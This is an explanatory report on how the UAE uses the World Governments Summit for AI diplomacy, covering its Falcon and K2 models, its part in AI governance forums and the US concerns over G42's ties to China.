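# The World Governments Summit and the UAE's AI Diplomacy

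## What is the World Governments Summit, and what does the UAE have to show there in AI?

The World Governments Summit is a conference on government that Dubai has hosted every year since 2013. For three days, usually in February, the United Arab Emirates brings together heads of government, ministers, company chiefs and officials of international organisations for speeches, panels and closed meetings. It began as the Government Summit and took its present name in 2015, when the organisers set out to turn the yearly event into a permanent organisation serving more than 150 governments. A foundation with close ties to the state runs it. The foundation's chairman, Mohammad Al Gergawi, is the UAE's minister of cabinet affairs, and one of its vice-chairs, Omar Al Olama, is the minister of state for artificial intelligence.

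The UAE wants American chips, American companies that know how to use them, and a say in the international rules on AI, none of which it can supply itself. It wants the chips and companies mostly for compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and power needed to train and use AI models. To buy the best chips, the country needs an export licence, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to send a controlled product to a given country or buyer. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces those controls. Its constant concern is diversion, in which controlled chips, or the use of them, pass to a party that is not allowed to have them. Emirati laboratories mostly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

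### Counting the guests

Published figures for attendance at the summit differ. Dubai Media Office's *UAE President and Mohammed bin Rashid welcome the UAE guests* (2026), published the day before the 2026 edition opened, reports that the organisers expected more than 6,250 participants, including over 500 ministers and more than 700 chief executives. They also expected "more than 60 heads of state and government and their deputies". Middle East Online's *Leaders gather in Dubai as World Governments Summit shifts focus to AI* (2026) omits the deputies and describes all 60 as heads of state or government, while another published count gives only "more than 35" heads of state. The Middle East Online article also describes the organisers' 87 winners of "the Nobel Prize and other prestigious scientific awards" as 87 Nobel laureates.

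It also calls the 2026 edition the largest so far. That may be true of the number of leaders, but it is harder to reconcile with a published count of 10,000 participants for 2023, unless the two figures cover different kinds of guest.

AI is one of many topics at the summit. The 2026 programme had more than 445 sessions, with separate meetings on tourism, sport, retail and aviation. Visiting leaders often make their own announcements. The Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, for example, used the opening session to announce a ban on social media for under-16s.

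### Dubai hosts, Abu Dhabi owns

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and the two relevant here are Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Dubai's economy depends on trade, tourism and conferences, while Abu Dhabi has most of the country's oil and sovereign wealth. Abu Dhabi's ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is the country's president, and Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, is vice-president and prime minister. Dubai hosts the summit, but the AI companies, laboratories and funds that an American chipmaker would want to meet belong to Abu Dhabi.

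G42, an AI and cloud company, is the best known of them. Its subsidiary Core42 handles its cloud and data-centre business. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, oversees G42. The US government has watched G42 most closely because of its past ties to China, and Microsoft bought a stake in it in 2024.

MGX invests state-backed money in AI companies, chips and data centres. G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, founded it in 2024, and it has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX as well as G42. He therefore oversees a company that wants American chips and a fund that owns shares in the American laboratories that could fill that company's data centres, which gives much more leverage than a conference can.

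The other two bodies make models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. The emirate's government owns both, as Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* points out. The council's secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the president on strategic research. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is a state-founded university that trains large models through its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), set up in May 2025 with offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The university is also training 80,000 federal employees to work with AI agents.

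### Falcon

The UAE first became known in AI through TII's Falcon models. In 2023 the institute released Falcon in three sizes, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It trained the 7-billion model on 1.5 trillion tokens, or word fragments, the 40-billion model on 1 trillion and the 180-billion model on 3.5 trillion.

Falcon's training data set it apart at the time. Most developers mixed web text with books, papers and other hand-picked collections, but TII bet that web text alone would be enough if it was cleaned thoroughly. Its engineers took Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, stripped out menus and advertisements, removed spam and gibberish, and then deleted near-identical passages. The resulting dataset, RefinedWeb, supplied more than 80% of the training text. According to OSAI Index's *Falcon*, TII published only a small sample of RefinedWeb,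 so outsiders could run Falcon but not rebuild it.

The licence changed as TII learned what developers would accept. At first, companies that earned enough from the 40-billion-parameter model owed TII a royalty. TII waived the royalty in the summer of 2023 and moved the two smaller models to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits nearly any use. The 180-billion-parameter model came with stricter terms, including limits on selling access to it as a hosted service.

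Al Bannai announced the Falcon Foundation at the summit in February 2024. The non-profit was meant to promote open-source generative AI, involve outside developers in decisions about Falcon and give them computing resources. The Technology Innovation Institute (2024) pledged $300 million as founding member. Middle East AI News compared the plan to the Linux Foundation, which supports the open-source Linux operating system, and argued that Falcon's backers had one advantage over Meta or the French start-up Mistral because they were a government selling to other governments.

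The sales pitch was sovereign AI, the idea that a country should control the data, models and computing that its public services depend on. A ministry keeps that control if it runs Falcon on its own machines, but not if it sends its files to OpenAI's servers. During the same summit, Serbia and the Brazilian state of São Paulo signed memoranda of understanding on Falcon. Such memoranda involve little commitment, and Middle East AI News warned that these relationships would last only if people adopted the technology. Still, the summit served as a trade fair by bringing Falcon and its customers together.

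The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) released its later, smaller Falcon models under its own name and licence. Falcon-H1 came out in May 2025 in six sizes, from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters. Its new internal design runs attention and a state-space model side by side. Attention, the mechanism used in ordinary transformers, the architecture behind most chatbots, compares each new token with all the earlier ones. It is accurate but needs more computation as the text gets longer. A state-space model updates a fixed-size summary with each token, which takes less computation but can lose detail. Falcon-H1 uses attention to look up exact details and the state-space model to carry the long context.

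Falcon H1R 7B, released in January 2026, adds step-by-step reasoning to that design. TII first trained it on long worked solutions in mathematics, code and science, some of them 48,000 tokens long. It then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to one problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. TII's *Introducing Falcon H1R 7B* reports that the model averages 74.0% on mathematics tests, against 63.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has more than four times as many parameters. On general tests it scores 49.5%, below the 53.1% of Apriel 1.5, a 15-billion-parameter model. The hybrid design makes it faster on long answers, where it produces about 1,500 tokens per second on each chip, nearly double the rate of Qwen3 8B.

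Those are the maker's own numbers, and The Decoder, a technology news site, cautioned that benchmark scores only loosely reflect performance in real use, especially for small models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave H1R 16 points on version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a respectable score for a model under 12 billion parameters. TII said the score was not higher partly because the index had shifted weight from mathematics towards agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps. That is a fair point, but agentic work is also what customers now buy. Opper's *Falcon-H1R-7B*, a vendor's page that repeats Artificial Analysis's figures, ranks the model 351st of 524.

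TII's work is more clearly needed in Arabic. It released Falcon-Arabic in May 2025 and the stronger Falcon-H1-Arabic in January 2026. According to Technology Innovation Institute's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*, it greatly expanded its dialect data for the newer family because models trained mainly on formal Arabic cope badly with the way people speak in Cairo or the Gulf.

Even here the lead ended in April 2026, when *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) presented an Arabic adaptation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that beat the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1-Arabic on all seven benchmarks of a standard Arabic suite. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger, so the comparison was uneven, but a ministry choosing a model does not make allowances for size. The result weakens the argument that Arabic speakers need a model built at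 home, since adapting a foreign one may be enough.

TII's newest release goes narrower still. In October 2026, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), it launched three models:

- Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion model for the Emirati dialect. It scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of everyday Emirati speech, figurative expressions, heritage and poetry, ahead of every open model in the comparison.
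- Falcon-ASR, a 1.6-billion model that turns speech into text in six language varieties, Emirati among them. On Emirati speech it beat a model with 30 billion parameters.
- Falcon OCR Arabic, which reads Arabic text, tables and formulas from scanned documents.

These are useful products that an Emirati ministry with an archive to digitise has good reason to build, but a foreign laboratory has little commercial reason to. TII's focus has changed considerably since 2023, when its models were competing on size with the largest open models in the world.

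### K2

MBZUAI took over that contest. Its K2 line (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2) drew wide attention in September 2025 with K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built with G42. In their announcement, MBZUAI and G42 (2025) wrote that it outperformed flagship reasoning models 20 times its size.

The claim had two problems. K2 Think was a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the expensive early part of the work was not Emirati. Researchers at ETH Zurich also disputed the evaluation within days. They found that some of the mathematics problems in the tests also appeared in the training data. They objected that the published scores came from a system that picked the best of three answers with the help of another model, while the rival models got no such help. They concluded that K2 Think was no better than other models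 of its size in a fairer set-up.

The university then dealt with the first problem by training its own base model. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes a model built from scratch that outperformed Qwen2.5-72B and came close to Qwen3-235B. K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model built on that base, followed in January 2026. MBZUAI (2026) called it the first version to be open from end to end, starting with the pre-training data, and presented it as a milestone for the UAE's technological sovereignty.

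K2 Horizon followed on 3 September 2026, when MBZUAI (2026) released six models, all under Apache 2.0, ranging from 0.9 billion parameters, small enough for a watch, to 375 billion. The largest is a mixture of experts that uses only 23 billion of its parameters for any one token, which keeps the running cost down. The institute also reports a technique that writes blocks of tokens in parallel, roughly tripling the speed.

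K2 Horizon's selling point is its openness. Most "open" models, including the leading Chinese ones, come as finished weights with little information about how they were made. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that the K2 Horizon release also included the training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training), so that others could retrace the work. The interview appeared in The Express Tribune as *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). However, IFM's documentation for the flagship model, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, lists only the final checkpoint as already out, while the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released".

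How good is it? On IFM's own figures the flagship holds up well against open models of its season. It scores 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, ahead of the Chinese MiniMax-M3 at 65.2% and behind GLM 5.2, also Chinese, at 77.9%. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it manages 8.6% to GLM's 20.9%. Independent figures from late 2026, in Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, are less kind:

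| Model | Maker | Total parameters | Intelligence Index v5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | Tencent (China) | 774 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 552 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z AI (China) | 753 billion | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 1.1 trillion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba (China) | 27 billion | 20 |
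| K2 Horizon | IFM (UAE) | 375 billion | 18 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection (US) | 501 billion | 18 |

The most relevant comparison in the table is with Qwen3.8 27B, which scores slightly higher than K2 Horizon while using about as much computation per token and a fraction of the memory. Some of the gap between K2 Horizon and the models above it arises because several of them are newer than the ones IFM chose for its comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives K2 Horizon 31 points, well above the median of 18 for large open models. That score apparently comes from a different version of the index, so it does not belong in the table, and neither does Falcon H1R's score of 16 on version 4.0.

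The UAE has competent open models, including one unusually transparent family, but they trail the best Chinese ones by some distance. They may still be good enough for diplomacy, since few of the ministers who come to Dubai will have checked how the models rank. *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, by Ata in Gulf News, says the World Bank's 2026 development report cites the Falcon models in its praise of the country.

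In i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026), the analyst Obaid AlZaabi doubts that the models are the UAE's goal and says it plans to sell computing power to a region running from the Balkans and East Africa to the Indian subcontinent. The UAE has the energy and capital for this but depends on the United States for chips.

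## How has the UAE used the summit to seek a say in the rules for AI?

The UAE does not belong to the G7, the G20 or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose mostly rich members write many of the world's non-binding rules on technology. It can, however, invite people to its own summit. Omar Al Olama, who became the world's first minister for AI in 2017, has used the summit since 2018 to bring together in Dubai people who write AI rules or want to. This has led to some reports, several memorable remarks and a modest part in one international standard.

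### The roundtables

Al Olama's first attempt was the Global Governance of AI Roundtable, a one-day forum on 10 February 2018. His partner was The Future Society, a think tank at the Harvard Kennedy School. The Future Society's *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018) counts almost 100 participants from more than 20 countries and describes the think tank as an invited contributor. The UN Internet Governance Forum's workshop page *Maturing efficient processes for global governance of AI* (2018) puts the number at over 100 and says the think tank, commissioned by the minister, led the work of organising the event.

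The roundtable produced a summary report. Juárez Mojica (2019), a Mexican telecoms commissioner who attended the following year, attached the organisers' digest of it to his trip report. Much of the digest was typical of AI ethics meetings at the time, such as the advice to root the rules in human values, keep people involved in decisions and look beyond GDP when measuring AI's effects. The practical proposals were government-sponsored evaluations of AI systems, exchanges through which people could control the use of their data, and regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies try out a new technology under supervision before it settles the rules. Sam Altman suggested a sandbox to the same minister six years later.

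The second roundtable, on 10 February 2019, was much larger, with 250 attendees according to the World Governments Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable*. The organisers divided the work among 14 expert groups, on subjects including the geopolitics of AI, AI in the courts, adoption in developing countries and the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas. The organisers drafted background papers, planned two rounds of calls for each group over the winter and assigned every participant to four topics. They wanted the roundtable to become "the world's authoritative forum" on AI governance and thought this would require annual meetings.

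Havrda (2019), in *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019*, describes the subcommittee he chaired on gradual economic and social change. Its members discussed a tax on attention, which companies would pay based on how much of their users' time they took up. They also considered letting firms deduct an investment from their taxes immediately if it came with a plan for the staff. He reports support in the wider roundtable for a "CERN for AI", an international project to build AGI modelled on the European physics laboratory, with a separate body to agree on who gets the benefits. The participants attended as experts and could not commit governments to any of these proposals.

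### What Dubai left in the OECD principles

A smaller meeting the same week, held by an OECD expert group, had more effect. The OECD had set up the group, known as AIGO, in 2018, with more than 50 experts, to draft principles for trustworthy AI. The 2020 edition of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the group's four meetings: two in Paris, one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the last at the summit in Dubai.

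Juárez Mojica also attended, and he reports that the experts reviewed the whole text and its structure on 8 and 9 February and approved it in general terms. He co-moderated a subgroup that had to define AI in terms that were technically sound, clear to non-specialists and flexible enough to last. The subgroup finished its proposal in Dubai, with diagrams for an annex. An OECD committee approved a draft in mid-March, and ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20 drew its own AI principles from it a month later.

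The experts settled their text at the Dubai meeting, but it is hard to find anything Emirati in the wording. The big roundtable cannot have shaped the text, because it met the day after the experts had finished. The UAE had one member in the group, Al Olama's adviser Cyrus Hodes. He had directed The Future Society's AI Initiative at the time of the first roundtable, and the initiative's co-founder, Nicolas Miailhe, sat in the group as an invited expert. The two men may have brought ideas with them, but they were two among more than 50. In the group's membership list, the OECD thanks the UAE's AI ministry for hosting a meeting, and thanks MIT in the same sentence.

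The current edition of the OECD's Recommendation drops even that credit, mentioning "four meetings" without listing the places. In November 2023 the OECD also replaced the 2019 definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. The UAE was slow to sign up to the standard it had helped to finish. Countries outside the OECD can adhere to the principles, and eight had done so by December 2023, according to an OECD report, but the UAE was not among them.

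### Altman's watchdog

By 2024 the summit was drawing the heads of the AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined Al Olama by video on 13 February. *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI* (Newman, 2024) reports that he thought it very hard to get regulation right "in a vacuum" and wanted a contained place where people could live with new AI systems and see what went wrong. He suggested that the UAE could be that place and could later lead talks on global rules.

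The other suggestion was a global oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Gulf News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman proposes global oversight agency for AI* (2024) quotes Altman calling for audits and safety measures before anyone deploys AGI or superintelligence. He had already proposed such a body on a visit to Abu Dhabi in June 2023, as The Star's *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023) reported, and Al Olama had also backed the idea before.

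Of the two suggestions, the UAE can carry out only the sandbox on its own. Al Olama replied that Dubai had already started a sandbox, though making it global would take time. An inspectorate would need the consent of the countries whose laboratories it inspected, above all the United States and China. The UAE can host talks between those countries, but it cannot make them accept inspectors, and no such agency exists.

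Altman also had reasons to be polite, because he was looking for Middle Eastern investors in a chip project for which the press had reported a figure of $7 trillion. Al Olama opened the session with a joke about raising the same sum. Altman's praise is therefore poor evidence that the UAE was suited to the job.

Asked what he would do as the UAE's AI minister for a day, Altman said he would bring experts from around the world to a one-day conference on governing the most powerful systems. Al Olama replied, "Consider it done; we will do it" (Abdulla, 2024, *OpenAI CEO wants to organise AI summit in UAE*).

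It does not seem to have happened, at least not in that form. The nearest match is the Abu Dhabi Global AI Summit of November 2025, hosted by G42, Microsoft, the Responsible AI Future Foundation and the media company GZero. *Goal of AI should be to improve quality of life* (Badam, 2025) describes a day devoted to electricity, internet access and AI for the Global South, with speakers including Al Olama, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and the US interior secretary Doug Burgum. The article mentions neither Altman nor a watchdog. The Government of Dubai also held an AI Retreat for more than 150 experts in 2025, as part of a week of AI events.

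### Huang's argument and a white paper

At the 2024 summit, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made an argument that suited his hosts better. He said that every country should have its own AI infrastructure and keep control of its own data, according to The Circuit's *Sam Altman*. This is the case for sovereign AI, the idea behind the Falcon Foundation, which TII announced at the same summit. Nvidia profits from the idea because it sells more chips if every state builds its own data centres than if most states rent from three American cloud companies. Buyers also have a reason to support it, because if the main providers serve a few countries, rules that those countries write for themselves can cut off everyone else.

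That worry appears in *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025), a UAE government white paper on a closed-door discussion at the summit. The paper gives no date for the meeting, but it was almost certainly in 2024, since the paper cites Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023 as a recent model. The 33 listed delegates include Huang, Palantir's Alex Karp, Meta's Yann LeCun, Amazon's chief technology officer, an American under-secretary of commerce, and ministers or officials from Egypt, Colombia, Mauritania, Lithuania and South Korea.

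The delegates' main recommendation was a universal ethical code for AI, ideally under a body such as the United Nations. They noted that about 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines already existed. They preferred rules on how people use AI to rules on how companies build it, because nobody could yet trace a model's answer back to its causes. They also wanted open-source foundation models, training for judges and regulators, and more data in neglected languages. One delegate said only 2% of what goes into language models was in Spanish. The paper, which the UAE's own AI office published, reports that the delegates considered the UAE an "ideal convening entity".

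The paper and Altman's talk take almost opposite views of AI's dangers. Altman had said that "very subtle societal misalignments" kept him awake at night. The paper's "consistent message" is that there is nothing to fear from AI, because it has little ability to deal with the real world, and that the best defence against its present faults is a better architecture. LeCun had been making much the same argument in public for years. That argument has aged badly, as the UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind.

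The UAE government heard both views in one week and has mostly adopted the white paper's. The government talks about use, access and outcomes, and seldom about inspecting laboratories.

### From Robin Li to the 2027 edition

Speakers at the February 2025 summit included Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search and AI company Baidu, as well as Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Oracle's Larry Ellison. Li spoke about business, arguing that companies would still have to spend heavily on data centres and cloud services even though the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had just shown how cheaply a strong model could run. Few Western events had such a mix of guests that year, but the diplomats working on a joint AI declaration were in Paris that week, at the French government's AI Action Summit.

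The 2026 summit did more of its AI work in smaller formats: a joint session of Microsoft and G42, bilateral AI dialogues between the UAE and other governments, and a closed session with the International Monetary Fund. These are sensible ways to do business, but they leave outsiders with little to judge and produce nothing that other countries could sign.

In November 2026 the foreign ministry and the summit's foundation briefed more than 100 ambassadors and diplomats on the 2027 summit, according to Al Bayan's *أكثر من 100 سفير ودبلوماسي يشاركون في اللقاء التنسيقي* (2026). The foundation has also begun to take the event abroad. That same month the Dominican Republic hosted a summit "dialogue" for Latin America and the Caribbean with ten heads of state, government and international organisations, according to allAfrica's *WGS Dialogue for Latin America and the Caribbean Explores Stronger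 Cooperation* (2026), a text supplied by the summit.

### Seats at other tables

The UAE's formal position on AI dates from 2024, when the cabinet approved six principles for its dealings with other countries: advancement, cooperation, community, ethics, sustainability and security. Few would object to these principles, and the country's aims are clearer from its speeches.

In July 2026, Al Olama spoke on behalf of the UAE's president in Geneva at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states. Aletihad's *Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a state news agency report, says he asked governments to shift from regulation to "governance of impact and outcomes", and from individual models to the whole system around them. That is close to the white paper's position, and it suits a country that wants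 to host the laboratories and their data centres. He also offered the UAE as an example, citing its plan to bring AI agents into half of government operations within two years. In May, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Al Otaiba, had gone further, calling the country a model for anyone who wants to move fast on AI (*Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026).

The UAE also regularly takes part in events held by the UN's telecommunications agency. Digital Watch's *Closing remarks* lists the head of the UAE's telecoms regulator as one of the three closing speakers at a governance dialogue with participants from more than 170 countries.

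The UAE's biggest gain has been the right to host a different summit. A series of intergovernmental AI summits began in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. In New Delhi the UAE secured the 2028 edition and the role of co-chair when Switzerland hosts in 2027, according to Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026). The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, to work on the preparations, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, wants the Geneva summit to concentrate on international law and has urged smaller nations to organise so that a few big powers do not govern AI alone, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. That agenda may be awkward for the UAE,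 which prefers outcomes to regulation.

G42 is offering other states "digital embassies", which let a country keep its data and AI systems in a data centre abroad while its own law continues to apply to them, much as it does to the files in an embassy. Estonia has had such an arrangement with Luxembourg since 2017. It gives a small state without the power or money for its own data centre some sovereignty over its data and AI systems. It also requires an agreement on whose courts and police may access the machines. If enough governments sign such agreements, the UAE will have written some binding rules for AI through contracts. The customers would still depend on American export rules for the chips in the data centres.

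### Is the UAE a good host?

Supporters of the UAE as a convener first cite its access to both Chinese and American figures. Li and the American executives shared a programme in Dubai, while the United States took part in the UN dialogue only at working level. Yet the white paper's list of delegates includes nobody from a Chinese company or ministry, so the two sides have mixed more on stage than in the discussion of rules. The UAE has also taken sides to some extent by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips and minerals, in January 2026. China is building a rival World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to found in July.

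Chief executives are a more common sight at such meetings than they were in 2024. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a G7 lunch with the heads of the leading AI companies and a new UN-backed commission that includes Huang and Smith.

The evidence for the next claim, that the UAE can move faster than international bodies, is mixed. The UN took almost two years to hold the first session of the AI dialogue it agreed on in 2024, while an Emirati minister can promise a conference during a conversation. However, the watchdog conference that Al Olama promised has still not taken place nearly three years later. The OECD, which had to satisfy dozens of governments, adopted a text a year after setting up an expert group.

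The claim about poorer countries has better support. Tanner and colleagues note that the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue, and that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The UAE is offering what those governments say they want. It has money, data centres to rent out and a conference that ministers from Mauritania and Colombia attend.

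The UAE's record on free speech counts against this effort. The country bans political parties and trade unions and punishes criticism of the state. In May 2018, a few months after the first roundtable, a court sentenced the human-rights activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison for his social media posts. A forum on AI governance has to discuss surveillance, censorship and the misuse of police data, but UAE residents cannot safely raise those subjects about their own government. G42 has also been accused of surveillance. The only recorded proposal about cameras at the 2019 roundtable came from Juárez Mojica, who suggested using smart cameras to strengthen security and the rule of law in cities.

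Defenders can point out that the summit has included foreign critics. Havrda thanks Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, for taking part in his subcommittee, even though unions are illegal in the UAE. The later record is weaker, since the white paper's foreword says that NGOs took part in the discussion but its list of delegates includes none.

The last complaint is that nothing the summit produces is binding, which is true of most AI diplomacy. OECD recommendations are not legally binding either, and the UN dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. But the OECD text has government signatories, a committee that reports on whether they follow it and a procedure for revising it, all of which the summit's reports lack. Dubai can host a real negotiation when someone else provides the procedures, as it did for the UN climate conference of 2023.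 Nearly 200 countries agreed there on a text about moving away from fossil fuels, under a president who also ran Abu Dhabi's state oil company. The OECD experts' two-day meeting in 2019 worked in the same way.

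## Why did Washington worry about G42, and what did the Microsoft deal settle?

For most of the first five years after its founding in 2018, G42 bought equipment from Chinese companies, owned shares in them and worked with them on research. That became a problem once it wanted the best American chips. US officials discussed putting it on the Entity List, a BIS trade blacklist of companies that need government permission to obtain American technology. In April 2024 Microsoft bought part of G42 instead, with the US government's encouragement.

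### The case against the company

The most concrete complaint was about G42's equipment. *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) reports that Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions, had supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre hardware. American officials believe Huawei's products expose users to Chinese espionage, which Huawei denies. G42 did not dispute that it had Chinese equipment. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, told the New York Times that the company was working with Microsoft to replace a "legacy technology supplier" and complied with all regulations.

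G42 also owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and partnered with the genomics company BGI. During the pandemic, G42 and BGI agreed to set up one of the world's largest Covid testing centres. American officials feared that China could get Americans' genetic data through tests donated to Nevada. BIS put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List in March 2023. G42 later described its dealings with Chinese companies as "standard practice among global technology companies", according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024).

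Washington also worried about G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. He comes from China, studied in Hawaii and became chief technology officer of the American software company MicroStrategy. In 2015 he moved to the UAE to run the AI division of DarkMatter, which employed former staff of the US National Security Agency and helped the Emirati authorities spy on rivals, activists and journalists. Its surveillance included American citizens, and the FBI investigated. The CIA wrote a classified report on Xiao. He has confirmed that he gave up his US citizenship to become an Emirati, saying he had answered "a call to action from this nation" (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*).

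Xiao also ran the company behind ToTok, a messaging app. American intelligence agencies concluded that the Emirati government was using it to track users' conversations and movements, according to *American National Security For Sale*, a 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats. DarkMatter and ToTok are evidence of Emirati spying but provide little evidence about China. They matter because Washington was about to rely on the word of people with that history.

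Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of a House committee on China, put most of this in a letter to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, on 3 January 2024. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) asked her to consider G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates for the Entity List, and to explain by 2 February why she had left any of them off. Ten of the 13 had a Chinese city in their names. The letter lists many connections, some of them weak, but gives no example of an American chip that had been diverted. It links Eric Xing of MBZUAI to the founder of a state laboratory in Beijing partly because the two had lectured at the same conferences.

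G42 replied a week later, "categorically" denying connections to the Chinese government or its military industry. It said its policy since 2022 had been to avoid Chinese companies in advanced technology. That is hard to reconcile with its announcement just a month earlier that it would phase out purchases from Huawei.

### Passing on chips, or renting them out

G42 could help China by handing over chips, software or knowledge of how to build a system, or by renting out computing power. A Chinese company with an account at a data centre in Abu Dhabi could upload its data, train a model on American chips and download the result. Counting the chips would not reveal this, because none would have left the data centre. The House letter warned that Huawei might acquire advanced hardware through G42 or use its cloud services.

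Stopping remote use is harder, because someone has to find out who the customers are, who owns them and what they are running. Xiao conceded part of the difficulty at a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023, saying that G42 could protect data it held, but that once data or models reached a client "you don't have that type of control anymore".

### "We cannot work with both sides"

G42's break with China became public in December 2023, but American officials had been demanding it for months. Much of what is known about those talks comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation of July 2026, which the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva summarises in *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*. In the spring of 2023 Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that the UAE would have to choose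 between American and Chinese technology. On a visit to the United States in June, the sheikh agreed to a list of demands that included an independent audit of G42.

That year G42 also reached an understanding with BIS that it would cut back its presence in China or face possible punishment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in UAE's G42, Will Get Board Seat* (2024).

The New York Times made the dispute public on 27 November, reporting that American officials had warned G42 and Emirati intelligence that China was using its relationship with the company for espionage. Two days later Xiao told the Fortune conference that he had not finished reading the article because "something more important happened". The following week he told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides. We can't." He added that Chinese companies were not leaders in AI anyway. He presented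 the decision to choose a side as commercial, though his chairman had accepted the American terms in June.

The White House wanted its own check on whether G42 was keeping its promises. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover, and he gradually became the person who told the Emiratis what Washington wanted changed. When American intelligence contradicted one of Xiao's assurances, Gannon quietly told him or Emirati officials, and the problem was soon resolved. G42 got rid of $150 million of Huawei equipment.

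The hints produced results, but they were a poor test of good faith, because a company that was cutting its Chinese ties would have responded the same way as one that was learning which ties the Americans could see.

### Where the Chinese shares went

In February 2024 G42's technology fund, 42XFund, said it had "divested from all its investments in China", according to the Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*. Two people with knowledge of the sale said it included the ByteDance shares.

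But five months later, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes on AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported that Lunate had taken over management of 42XFund, which had stakes in units of ByteDance and of the online retailer JD.com. Lunate belongs to a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of that conglomerate and is also G42's parent.

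The two reports are hard to reconcile, because a fund that had sold all its Chinese investments would have had none left for Lunate to manage. The fund may have sold only some of them, or "divested" may have meant only that the assets were leaving G42. Lunate declined to comment. It is also unclear whether G42 broke a promise, because the terms it agreed to on its Chinese assets are secret.

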